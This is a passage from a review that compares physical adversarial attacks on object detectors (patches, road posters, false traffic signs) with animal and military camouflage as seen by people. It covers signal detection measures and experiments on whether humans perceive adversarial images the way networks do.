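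Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) introduced a creation attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They used printed stickers to make a detector report stop signs that weren't there, and described the results as preliminary.

The usual score, mAP, doesn't distinguish these attacks from hiding attacks. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) made faint changes across whole images to attack YOLOv3, which had an mAP of 83.43 on PASCAL VOC. An attack that made objects vanish lowered it to 0.31, and one that created many false objects with high confidence lowered it to 1.41. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) recommends checking the false-negative rate for vanishing objects and the false-positive rate for invented ones.

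In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) recorded where the false boxes were. They printed 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple, a cat or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places. The researchers counted a patch as having fooled a detector if a box with a confidence above 0.3 had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch and was no more than twice the patch's size. The size limit excluded boxes on larger objects behind the patch, such as a bench.

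The table shows how often each detector responded to patches made for it, first with the patches pasted into COCO images and then in the photographs:

| Detector | Reported the intended object | Reported any object |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% → 17% | 89% → 43% |
| SSD | 23% → 6% | 70% → 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% → 3% | 78% → 29% |

Printing isn't the only reason for the drop. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%, and larger patches worked better in both tests.

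The right-hand column may also overstate the effect of the optimisation. Detectors often labelled the round patches as umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts and the square ones as televisions or books. A plain disc of bright cardboard might have produced some of the same boxes, but Braunegg and colleagues didn't photograph one. Boxes on patches had a similar distribution of confidence scores to other boxes, so a higher threshold would have removed both at similar rates.

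### Vehicles that exist only on a poster

A more recent test has the controls that APRICOT lacked. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed 2-by-4-metre posters that lie flat on the road and are meant to make a car's detector report a vehicle. The detectors use several cameras to estimate an object's position on the road in three dimensions. The researchers also optimised the posters to resemble the road surface, so that drivers would be less likely to notice them.

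The researchers inserted posters into 1,000 driving scenes, at two places in each, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted a success if the detector reported an object within a set distance of the poster's centre. They didn't use IoU because a car may brake for a false obstacle whatever its exact size and direction. These are some of the success rates for a distance of 2 metres:

| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Picture of a real vehicle | Optimised poster |
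|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

In the test without a poster, a box on a real vehicle rarely fell close enough to count, so chance explains very little of the optimised posters' success.

The picture of a real vehicle is a decoy because it works by looking like the target. Against BEVDet4D, it did almost as well as the optimised poster, so access to the model would gain an attacker little beyond a poster that people are less likely to notice. Against BEVFormer, the picture rarely worked, and the optimised poster succeeded seven times as often. A detector's resistance to ordinary decoys therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to adversarial ones.

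All of these rates include boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1. A car with a higher confidence threshold would report fewer false vehicles. The rates also depend on the distance allowed. For BEVDet, the optimised poster's success rate fell from 62.6% within 2 metres to 23.3% within half a metre.

### When one false detection is enough

Cars process a stream of images, and a system's memory can make false boxes matter more than misses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. A poster therefore has to work only once to create a false sign in such a system, while a patch meant to hide a real sign has to work at every moment when the system could detect and store it.

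If the approach to a sign contains *m* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *x*, the chances of success for the whole approach are

- *x*ᵐ for hiding the sign, and
- 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ for creating a false one.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating succeeds 97% of the time. An average over individual images would give 50% for both. The formulas exaggerate the gap because they treat the moments as independent. A patch that works at one distance will often work a little closer too.

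The researchers also tested hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and the patch had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Memory may be part of the reason, but the attackers also had no access to the cars' recognition models. The researchers predicted that false signs would be much more effective, but they didn't test them on the cars.

Other driving systems may respond differently. Wang, He and colleagues expect a driving system to filter out an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise, so they designed their posters to work from a range of distances. A brief false box would do little harm in such a system, but in one that stores every sign, it could determine what the driver sees until the car has passed the sign.

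## How camouflage works on human observers

Camouflage exploits the way people and animals see, while adversarial patches exploit what a detector has learned. In *How camouflage works*, Merilaita, Scott-Samuel and Cuthill (2017) name three ways camouflage can succeed: the observer doesn't detect the animal, doesn't recognise it, or doesn't choose it as a target. An observer who doesn't recognise the animal may have mistaken it for something else.

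### Hiding an object or making it pass for another

Most of these definitions come from Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Finding a signal hidden among noise*:

| Kind | How it works | What it interferes with |
|---|---|---|
| Background matching | Colour, brightness and pattern resemble the surroundings | Separating the object from its background |
| Disruptive colouring | Contrasting patches create false edges and break up the outline | Finding the object's edges and shape |
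| Countershading | The side facing the light is darker than the other side | Seeing solid shape from shadows |
| Distractive markings | A conspicuous mark draws attention away from the outline | Attending to the outline |
| Masquerade | The object looks like something of no interest, such as a twig | Recognising the object after detecting it |
| Mimicry | The animal looks like a different animal, often one that predators avoid | Recognising the animal after detecting it |

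Background matching can leave an animal's outline visible even when the colour and pattern match perfectly. Disruptive colouring breaks up that outline. If a dark patch at the edge of a moth's wing blends into dark bark, the pale part that remains doesn't have the shape of a moth. According to *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping*, a predator may see parts of the animal without connecting them into one piece of prey. Disruptive colouring can also delay recognition once the observer knows where to look. Sharman, Moncrieff and Lovell (2018), in *Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification*, measured how long a target had to be displayed before people could locate it and before they could identify it. People needed longer to identify targets whose disruptive patches had exaggerated edges.

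How well countershading hides an animal depends on the light. Galloway and colleagues describe a computer test in which people searched more slowly and less accurately when the target's shading suited the lighting of the scene. Distractive markings are the most disputed kind of camouflage, because a conspicuous mark can also give the animal away.

Masquerade can work without a matching background. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes an experiment in which chicks were given twig-like caterpillars on a blank surface. Chicks that had previously encountered twigs approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that hadn't. The caterpillars were in plain view, so the chicks must have seen them and mistaken them for twigs.

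Only masquerade and mimicry resemble a decoy, because in both the observer notices an object but mistakes it for something else. But masquerade usually causes a miss, whereas a decoy causes a false alarm. An observer who takes a tank for a haystack, for example, has missed the tank. Mimicry can cause either error, depending on what the observer is looking for. If a harmless fly looks like a wasp, a bird hunting flies fails to recognize it as prey, while a bird avoiding wasps has a false alarm.

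When a cuttlefish makes itself look like a rock, a predator that swims past may have mistaken it for a rock (masquerade) or not noticed it at all (hiding). Galloway and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish which has happened.

### Search times, clicks and eye movements

Researchers usually hide a target in a picture and measure how long people take to find it. Disruptive colouring lengthens search times by 57%, according to a meta-analysis cited by Billington, Hassall and Craddock (2024), in *Camouflage patterning modulates neural signatures of attention and decision-making*. *Developing and Evaluating a Target-Background Similarity Metric for Camouflage Detection* combines search time with three other measures:

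- The hit rate is the share of targets that people click on.
- A difficulty rating, from 1 to 7, records how hard each search felt.
- The length of the first eye movement to the target indicates how noticeable the target is from the corner of the eye.

Eye movements can also show how directly people search. In *On the Hunt*, Hess, Wismer and colleagues (2016) hid slightly distorted circles of forest in photographs of the same forest, then compared the distance each person's eyes travelled with the shortest route to the target. People's eyes travelled about 8 times the shortest distance to reach the largest circles and 16 times for the smallest.

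Search time can mislead when people give up. Suppose everyone finds a vehicle in one pattern after three seconds, but only half find a vehicle in another pattern, after two seconds. If researchers average only the successful searches, the second vehicle looks easier to find. If they count the time until people quit, as the similarity study did, impatient people make a vehicle look easier to find than it is. A hit rate avoids both problems but depends on how readily people report a target.

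### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell a target from its surroundings and how willing they are to report one. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes a version in which every scene gives the observer some evidence of a target. The amount varies by chance but is higher on average when a target is present. The observer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion.

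Researchers estimate sensitivity and bias from two rates. The hit rate is the share of scenes with a target in which the observer says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for scenes without one:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- Bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the observer can't tell the two kinds of scene apart. An observer with a negative *c* tends to say "yes", and one with a positive *c* tends to say "no".

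Suppose an army tests two patterns on separate groups of people. Each group sees 100 scenes with a hidden vehicle and 100 without.

| Pattern | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 0.51 |

Pattern A is the better camouflage, even though pattern B had the lower hit rate. People were better at distinguishing scenes with B from empty ones, but they found fewer vehicles because they were more reluctant to say "yes". If they had been as willing to say "yes" as the group shown A, the theory predicts that they would have found about 85 vehicles with about 32 false alarms, which is more vehicles and fewer false alarms than the other group.

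The problem arises because the two groups used different criteria. If the same people see both patterns in random order and don't know which to expect, the same false-alarm rate applies to both, and the hit rates rank the patterns correctly.

A harder search can increase both misses and false alarms. In *On the link between attentional search and the oculomotor system*, people looking for a target with a distinctive colour had a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. When they looked for a combination of features, the rates were 85% and 7%. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 3.9 and 2.5, respectively. The calculation is less reliable when either rate is close to 0 or 1, according to *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*.

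People, like VLMs, can correctly answer "yes" even if they picked the wrong object. With pattern A, people said "yes" to 40% of the empty scenes. If they also said "yes" to 40% of the scenes in which they had overlooked the vehicle, they found only about 67 vehicles and got the other 13 hits by luck.

### Patterns that people learn to find

Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013), in *Defeating Crypsis*, tested whether effective camouflage stays effective after people have seen it repeatedly. They had 420 people search for triangular "moths" in photographs of oak bark and touch each one on a screen. A program based each moth's appearance on the bark around it. Background-matching moths had dark patches that stayed clear of the edge, while disruptive moths had some that touched it. Other moths had no pattern, or had a single white or green mark as a possible distraction.

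The researchers also varied contrast. Low-contrast moths had two similar greys, high-contrast moths had a clearly lighter and a clearly darker grey, and extreme-contrast moths were black and white.

| Experiment | People | What each person searched for | Difference in learning between patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | One kind of moth | None found |
| 2 | 40 | Four kinds, all on screen together | Faster for high contrast |
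| 3 | 80 | Five kinds, one moth at a time | None found |
| 4 | 120 | Two kinds, one moth at a time | Depended on the pair |

People took longest to find high-contrast disruptive moths in every experiment that included them. Contrast improved camouflage only up to a point, since people found black and white background-matching moths faster than low-contrast ones. Distractive marks never made moths harder to find. In the first experiment, people found moths with a green mark faster than low-contrast moths without one, while a white mark made no clear difference.

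In the second experiment, search times fell faster for high-contrast moths than for low-contrast ones, whether or not the pattern was disruptive. Troscianko and colleagues conclude that high contrast makes a moth harder to find at first but easier to learn. High contrast might therefore benefit a rare animal more than a common one that the same predators meet every day.

The evidence for faster learning of high-contrast disruptive moths is mixed. With four moths on the screen, people may have started looking for the high-contrast ones first, which would shorten the search times for those moths even if people had become no better at seeing them. The fourth experiment avoided this by showing one moth at a time, where the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The high-contrast disruptive moths also remained harder to find throughout both experiments,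 so the idea that low-contrast moths would eventually become the harder ones to find is an extrapolation.

In another part of the fourth experiment, people found moths with a white mark faster overall than plain background-matching moths, but improved less with practice. Troscianko and colleagues suggest that people searched for white marks and sometimes mistook bright spots on the bark for them. Such a mistake would be a human version of a wrong-target detection. The software recorded where people touched the screen, but the published results are search times, which can't confirm the explanation.

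### Edge disruption and certainty

Billington and colleagues looked at how sure people were as well as how well they did. They analysed results from 18 people, who each completed 348 trials while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In each trial:

1. Four squares of bark appeared for 0.6 seconds, one of them containing a bark-textured triangle that pointed up or down.
2. After about a second, a plain grey triangle appeared for 0.1 seconds.
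3. The person had 2.5 seconds to say whether the two triangles pointed the same way.
4. The person rated the answer as a guess, fairly sure or certain.

A computer model measured edge disruption by comparing how much of the texture near the triangle's edges ran across them with how much ran along them. Greater disruption made people less accurate. Each extra unit of disruption reduced the odds of a correct answer by 29%, which would lower an accuracy of 77% to about 71%.

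Disruption had no clear overall effect on response time. Response times may have hidden a delay in recognition, because people couldn't answer until the grey triangle appeared and may have worked out the first triangle's shape by then. Someone who looked only at response times could also have missed the effect on accuracy.

People answered correctly in 77.3% of trials and wrongly in 15.5%. They gave no answer in the remaining 7.3%. Billington and colleagues interpreted this as people not having seen the camouflaged triangle, and counted these trials as errors.

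| Rating | Share of trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Fairly sure | 26.8% | 75.2% |
| Certain | 49.7% | 94.1% |

People were therefore certain but wrong in about 3% of all trials, which was roughly one in eight of their errors. Certainty was a good guide to accuracy, and disruption reduced both. In this test, camouflage mostly made people unsure instead of misleading them. But the errors were in judging which way a triangle pointed, not where it was. Some errors may also have come from misremembering the first triangle or pressing the wrong key.

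The brain recordings suggest that disruption acts early. About 0.3 to 0.4 seconds after the bark appeared, the brain produced a signal associated with shifting attention towards an object. This signal was weaker when the triangle had more disrupted edges, though the effect only just reached statistical significance. Two later signals were present when people felt fairly sure or certain, but absent when they guessed.

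One of these later signals builds up as a person approaches a decision. Its strength depended on how certain people were and how fast they answered, but not measurably on whether they were right. A confident mistake may therefore produce much the same signal as a confident correct answer, although the study had few confident mistakes to compare.

### Searching for the best colours and patterns

Troscianko and colleagues compared nine kinds of moth, but the number of possible colours and patterns is far too large to test on people one by one. Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, used neural networks to estimate results for untested colours. Ten people searched for coloured spheres in photographs of a forest and a desert, with 25% to 50% of each sphere hidden behind the foreground, and pressed a key to show which side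 of the screen the sphere was on. The researchers trained the networks on the response times, then used the networks to predict a time for each of the 16.8 million colours a screen can show.

They repeated the test with images altered to simulate red–green colour blindness, which resembles the colour vision of most mammals. These are approximate predicted times in milliseconds:

| Scene | Vision | Easiest colours | Hardest colours |
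|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Normal | 387 | 766 |
| Forest | Simulated colour-blind | 458 | 952 |
| Desert | Normal | 374 | 595 |
| Desert | Simulated colour-blind | 429 | 781 |

With normal colour vision, the hardest colours to find were dark green or khaki in the forest and sandy beige in the desert. Four new people then searched for spheres in easy, medium and hard colours, and their results agreed with the predictions. The sample was small, but the predicted differences were large.

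The best camouflage colour also depends on the observer's colour vision. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous in a forest to people with normal colour vision, but deer can't reliably tell orange from green. The simulated condition may exaggerate the disadvantage of colour blindness, because participants hadn't spent their lives seeing that way.

*The Camouflage Machine* (Fennell, Talas and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to two-colour patterns, of which there were about 6 × 10¹⁷. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. They started with random patterns and measured how long people took to find each one. After every 50 trials, the algorithm combined the patterns that had taken longest to find and added random changes. Forty people completed 1,000 trials each, half of them with the algorithm set to make patterns easier to find instead.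 The researchers then trained neural networks on the results and used them in place of people to continue the search.

To check the result, the researchers had 25 new people search for the 25 forest patterns that the networks rated hardest to find, a camouflage pattern that the British armed forces had used for over 40 years, and a plain khaki that was the average colour of the woodland. People took longer to find the forest patterns than the military pattern (*p* = 0.026) or the plain khaki (*p* = 0.047).

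This shows that the method can find effective camouflage, but not that the new patterns would hide a soldier better. Every target was a small sphere in a photograph, whereas a uniform has to work on a moving body, at many distances and in places its designers never photographed.

### Misses and wrong places

Both of Fennell and colleagues' studies recorded when people chose the wrong side of the screen, but the main articles report response times, not error rates. Even the error rate would understate how often people picked the wrong object. If someone mistook a random rock for the sphere, the answer would still count as correct about half the time, because the rock would be on the same side as the sphere.

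Like most benchmarks for camouflaged objects, these tests and those by Troscianko and by Billington had a target in every scene, so they can't show how often people see a target in an empty one. Hess and colleagues had 21 participants each judge 192 forest scenes, half with a hidden circle and half empty. The participants missed the circle more often than they reported one that wasn't there. But they answered by pressing one of two buttons, which didn't record where they saw the circle. When they correctly reported one, they may sometimes have been looking at the wrong patch of leaves.

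Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, tested whether people who detect a target know where it is. They might not, because in earlier work trained observers had responded as if a target were present when a scene contained no object but had the overall texture of scenes with one. Radiologists can similarly tell that a breast scan is abnormal when no lesion is visible.

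Six trained people looked at artificial scenes of densely packed fruit, leaves or nuts. Half the scenes hid a head or an unfamiliar object. The participants said whether a target was present, then clicked on its position in a blank frame. Their average *d′* was 2.39 when they could look for as long as they liked and 2.22 when they had 0.05 seconds. At a *d′* of 2.39, a person with no bias towards either answer would miss about 12% of targets and report a target in about 12% of the scenes without one.

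When trained people detected a target, they clicked about 1.4° from it on average, in scenes 16° wide. They were just as far off when they had to click on the centre of an empty scene, so most of the error probably came from pointing within a blank frame. This suggests that they generally knew where the target was. The test wasn't designed to show what people had mistaken for a target in a false alarm, because the instruction for empty scenes was to click on the centre.

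Tests of military camouflage patterns often count only clicks on the target. In *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns*, people clicked on almost every target in grassland but on fewer in woodland. Disruptive colours reduced the click rate in woodland and slightly raised it in grassland. The click rate shows the share of targets that people missed, but not how often they clicked on a bush instead.

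None of these results shows how often people confidently choose the wrong place. Researchers could measure this by combining methods they already use. People would search scenes with and without targets, click on what they found and rate their certainty before learning whether they were right. Clicking on a rock and rating the choice "certain" would be the human counterpart of a detector's high-confidence box on a decoy.

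## Human camouflage and adversarial attacks compared

If camouflage and adversarial attacks work in the same way, armies could use detectors to choose patterns that hide soldiers from people, and engineers could ask people which images are likely to fool a detector. Running a detector on a thousand photographs of camouflage is much cheaper than having people search them. Researchers have tested the analogy by showing adversarial images to people and camouflage to machines.

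### What the analogy assumes

Camouflage and adversarial attacks both develop by exploiting an observer's errors. Birds eat the moths they find, so the patterns that survive are the ones birds tend to overlook. An attacker's program similarly keeps the changes that increase a detector's errors. But an attacker with full access to the detector can also calculate how each pixel affects the output, while natural selection can only keep the patterns that happen to work.

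Camouflage and adversarial attacks also both exploit features that the observer relies on. Disruptive colouring works because people use edges to find objects, and an adversarial patch works because a detector responds to certain patterns of pixels. These features may be quite different, but if people respond even weakly to the ones an attack exploits, the attack should influence them too.

The analogy also depends on camouflage and adversarial attacks both being able to hide an object or make it pass for something else, but they are only loosely similar in this respect. A caterpillar that looks like a twig usually causes a miss, whereas a poster that makes a car's detector report a vehicle that isn't there causes a false alarm.

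There are two reasons to doubt the analogy between camouflage and adversarial attacks. Camouflage usually reduces the difference between an object and its surroundings, but a printed patch is often the most conspicuous thing in the scene. However, disruptive colours can have strong contrast, and some attacks change an image too faintly for people to notice. Camouflage also seems to work on a wider range of observers. Moths that evolved to hide from birds are hard for people to find too, while patches often lose much of their effect on detectors they weren't made for. Camouflage still depends on the observer to some extent, since a tiger's orange coat stands out more to people than to deer, which have trouble telling orange from green.

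People can also move, look again and learn. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) note in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* that even a well-camouflaged object becomes conspicuous to both people and machines once it moves. A detector in a car also gets many views of an object, but it may analyze each frame separately, and it doesn't learn from its mistakes unless someone retrains it. People searching for moths in Troscianko and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, got faster within a single session.

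### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. The labels came from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The pictures came from five sets of adversarial images and included meaningless patterns that a network had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel" and photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

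In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 meaningless patterns, each with the network's label and another label picked at random. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. That share was between 81% and 91%.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. In one version of the task, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone guessing at random would match the network once on average. The measure counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with one match. By this standard, 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network. The actual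 figure was about 90%, which is better than chance, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement in each experiment. The last column below converts that average to the share of labels people would have had to know if they had guessed the rest, using the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Images | Options | Chance | Agreement | Share known |
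|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
| The same patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| The same patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 19% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 6% |
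| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 47% |
| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 19% |

The first four rows use the same 48 patterns. If people had recognised about half of them, they would have picked the right label from the full list about half the time, but they did so only 10% of the time. With two options, they could often succeed by rejecting the worse one. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even to someone who would never have called it a bagel. Still, 10% is almost five times the chance level, so people did get some information about the network's answer from the patterns.

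The photographs with noise in one corner are the closest to adversarial patches. In one, noise covering about 2% of the image made a network label a daisy as a jaguar. Zhou and Firestone report that the attack's inventors noticed that the noise sometimes looked like a small version of the target object. Some patches may therefore work partly as decoys, which would make them easier for people to interpret. But people had only two options in this test too, so the 73.5% probably overstates how well they could interpret the noise.

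In the experiment with television static, people also became more accurate over the eight trials, with a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people could learn to anticipate a network's mistakes. But all eight images were on the screen in every trial, so people may have improved by ruling out the images they had already chosen.

### Harder choices

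Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features, such as colour, to rule out labels. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the meaningless patterns, each with four labels to choose from. Half of the people saw the network's label with three random ones, and the other half saw it with three that the researchers had picked because they shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

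Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but only 28.5% with similar ones, where chance was 25%. The difference from chance was 1.54 standard deviations in the first case and 0.30 in the second. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even with 1,000 possible labels.

The researchers picked the alternative labels by eye, so some of them may have suited the image better than the network's label did. This would explain the low agreement, but the analogy would still fail. If the curve looks as much like a table lamp as a volcano to people, a network that relied on the same features should have given the two labels similar scores.

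In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues compared two patterns for each label, the ones people had judged most and least like the object. The network was equally confident about both. People agreed with it far more often than chance on the patterns they found most convincing, and less often than chance on the others. The network's confidence therefore didn't come from the resemblance that people saw. The researchers also made new static-like images with a standard attack method and showed people three at a time. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

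Dujmović and colleagues tested whether attacks fail on people because they transfer poorly in general, using 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels shared features with the image. An attack can therefore transfer well between networks and still have little effect on people.

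This counts against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that visible, robust attacks that transfer between systems will tend to produce images that people see as resembling the intended object. People did agree with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but an image would make a poor decoy if people stopped seeing the resemblance when given a better alternative.

Zhou and Firestone point out that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. An image classifier can't make this distinction because it must give every image one of its labels, which may explain much of the gap. Detectors have an advantage because they can report that no object is present, but they still draw boxes with high confidence around unfamiliar objects, as Dhamija and colleagues found with elephants.

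### Brief glimpses and faint changes

The experiments so far asked people to interpret images that already fooled a network. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead altered photographs to fool both people and networks. They chose changes that would make several networks misclassify the photographs, and matched the networks' input to the early stages of human vision. According to Zhou and Firestone, the altered images had to fool the networks after passing through a model of the retina, and people saw them for 63 milliseconds.

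The alterations influenced people's answers. When researchers altered a picture of a cat to make networks label it a dog, people were also slightly more likely to call it a dog. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks confidently misclassified the same kind of image. The alteration might also have made the cat harder to see without making it look more like a dog.

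Several of the same researchers addressed this problem in a later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, another test of brief viewing, 38 people chose between an image's true class and the class that the attack aimed for. The control images had the same alteration turned upside down, which changes an image by the same amount but has little effect on networks. People made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the real attack (*d* = 0.66, or about two thirds of a standard deviation).

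The alterations in this test were large, up to 32 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so they could have hidden useful details. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the effect.

Their next three experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), Google DeepMind's report on the study, gives the example of a vase of flowers. An attack makes a network label one version "cat" and the other "truck", and people choose the more cat-like one. Neither looks anything like a cat, so people should pick each version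 half of the time if the attack has no influence on them.

| Pair of images | People | Choices above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to look more or less like its true class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered towards another class, or with the same change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards one of two other classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last row is the strongest evidence that people respond to some of the same features as networks. Both versions contain a real attack, so covered details are unlikely to explain why people chose the "cat" version when the question was about cats. Stronger alterations had a larger effect, but Elsayed and Mozer report that it appeared even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels.

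The effect is also very small. To choose the predicted image 56% of the time, people would need to know the answer in only 12% of cases and guess the rest. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.2, compared with more than 2 for the trained observers in Branch and colleagues' search test.

These results support the idea that attacks exploit features people also use, but they don't show that attacks deceive people. Elsayed and Mozer say that people still saw the original object clearly and typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. Where a network might report a cat with high confidence, a person sees a vase and picks the "cat" version slightly more often only because they have to choose.

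Limits of human eyesight could explain part of the remaining difference between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone left faint whole-image attacks out of their experiments, partly because people may lack the visual acuity to notice these changes, even if they recognise objects in much the same way as networks. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main explanation, because the same method produced some images that people could interpret and others that they couldn't. Networks also fail after changes to an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see.

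### Helmets in a wood and on a heath

If the same camouflage is hard for both people and machines to detect, a program could replace some of the people in camouflage trials. *Camouflage Assessment* (Volonakis, Matthews and colleagues, 2018) describes a program built to imitate the early stages of human vision. It filters an image for lines and edges of different sizes and directions, much as cells in the visual cortex do, then estimates how likely each part of the image is to show a helmet rather than background.

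The researchers photographed a military helmet with different covers in a wood and on a heath, 3.5 to 7.5 metres from the camera. In each trial, people saw two scenes for a quarter of a second each and said which one contained the helmet, so guessing would be right half of the time. There were 22 participants for the wood and 20 for the heath. The correlations between their accuracy and the program's results were high:

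| Task | Wood | Heath |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the helmet at a known position | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Detecting it in greyscale images | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Detecting it in colour images | 0.89 | 0.68 |

These figures compare only five covers in the wood and six on the heath. One was the bright blue of United Nations peacekeepers, which Volonakis and colleagues included as an easy target. A single easy target can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose people detect four camouflage patterns 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% of the time, a program detects the same patterns 66%, 64%, 62% and 60% of the time, and both detect the blue helmet 95% of the time. The correlation is 0.95, although the program ranks the four patterns in the opposite order.

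The program's detection score also came only from the part of the image containing the helmet, so it would have been the same even if the program had rated a rock as more helmet-like. People said which scene contained the helmet but not where they had seen it. The correlations therefore show that people and the program tended to find the same covers easy or hard, but not that they made the same mistakes.

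### YOLO as a judge of camouflage

Volonakis and colleagues designed their program to mimic human vision, which makes its results more likely to agree with those of human observers. Van der Burg and colleagues instead used YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast version of the YOLO detector trained on ordinary photographs. They pasted a man in various camouflage suits into one photograph of bushes and sand and one of a city, and used the detector's confidence to measure how visible he was.

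Six people, two of them members of the research team, then looked at 64 of these images. They pressed a key when they found the man and clicked on where he had been. They also looked away from him and moved their gaze gradually closer until they could identify him from the corner of the eye. The farther their gaze was from him at that point, the more conspicuous he was. The researchers repeated the test with 14 frames from a film of a soldier walking through a forest.

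| Correlation between | Pasted images | Film |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO's confidence and people's search time | −0.65 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| YOLO's confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| People's search time and conspicuity | −0.84 | −0.05 (not significant) |

In the pasted images, people found the man faster, and he was more conspicuous, when YOLO's confidence was higher. In the film, YOLO's confidence didn't predict search time, but neither did the conspicuity results from people. The soldier was easy to find in every frame, usually within three quarters of a second, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. The film is weak evidence for or against using YOLO to predict how easily people find a target.

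People and YOLO disagreed most clearly at close range. One suit had a fractal pattern of irregular patches at many scales, like those in natural scenes, in colours taken from the bushes. YOLO usually became less confident as the man got farther away, but when he wore this suit in the city, its confidence rose with distance. Van der Burg and colleagues think that the high-contrast patches made parts of his body, such as an arm, seem to be missing when he was near. People can recognise a person from a few visible parts, while YOLO appeared to need most of the body. YOLO also failed to detect the soldier in the film when he squatted.

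In the city, people found the man faster when his suit had the colours of the bushes (860 milliseconds on average) than when it had the colours of the city (935 milliseconds). Based on YOLO's results alone, the bush-coloured fractal suit would look like good camouflage there, so an army that relied on YOLO could choose a suit that makes its soldiers easier for people to see.

The overall correlation barely reflects this because most of the possible positions for the man were far away, so results from close range had little effect on the average. Similarly, a few decoys have little effect on average precision.

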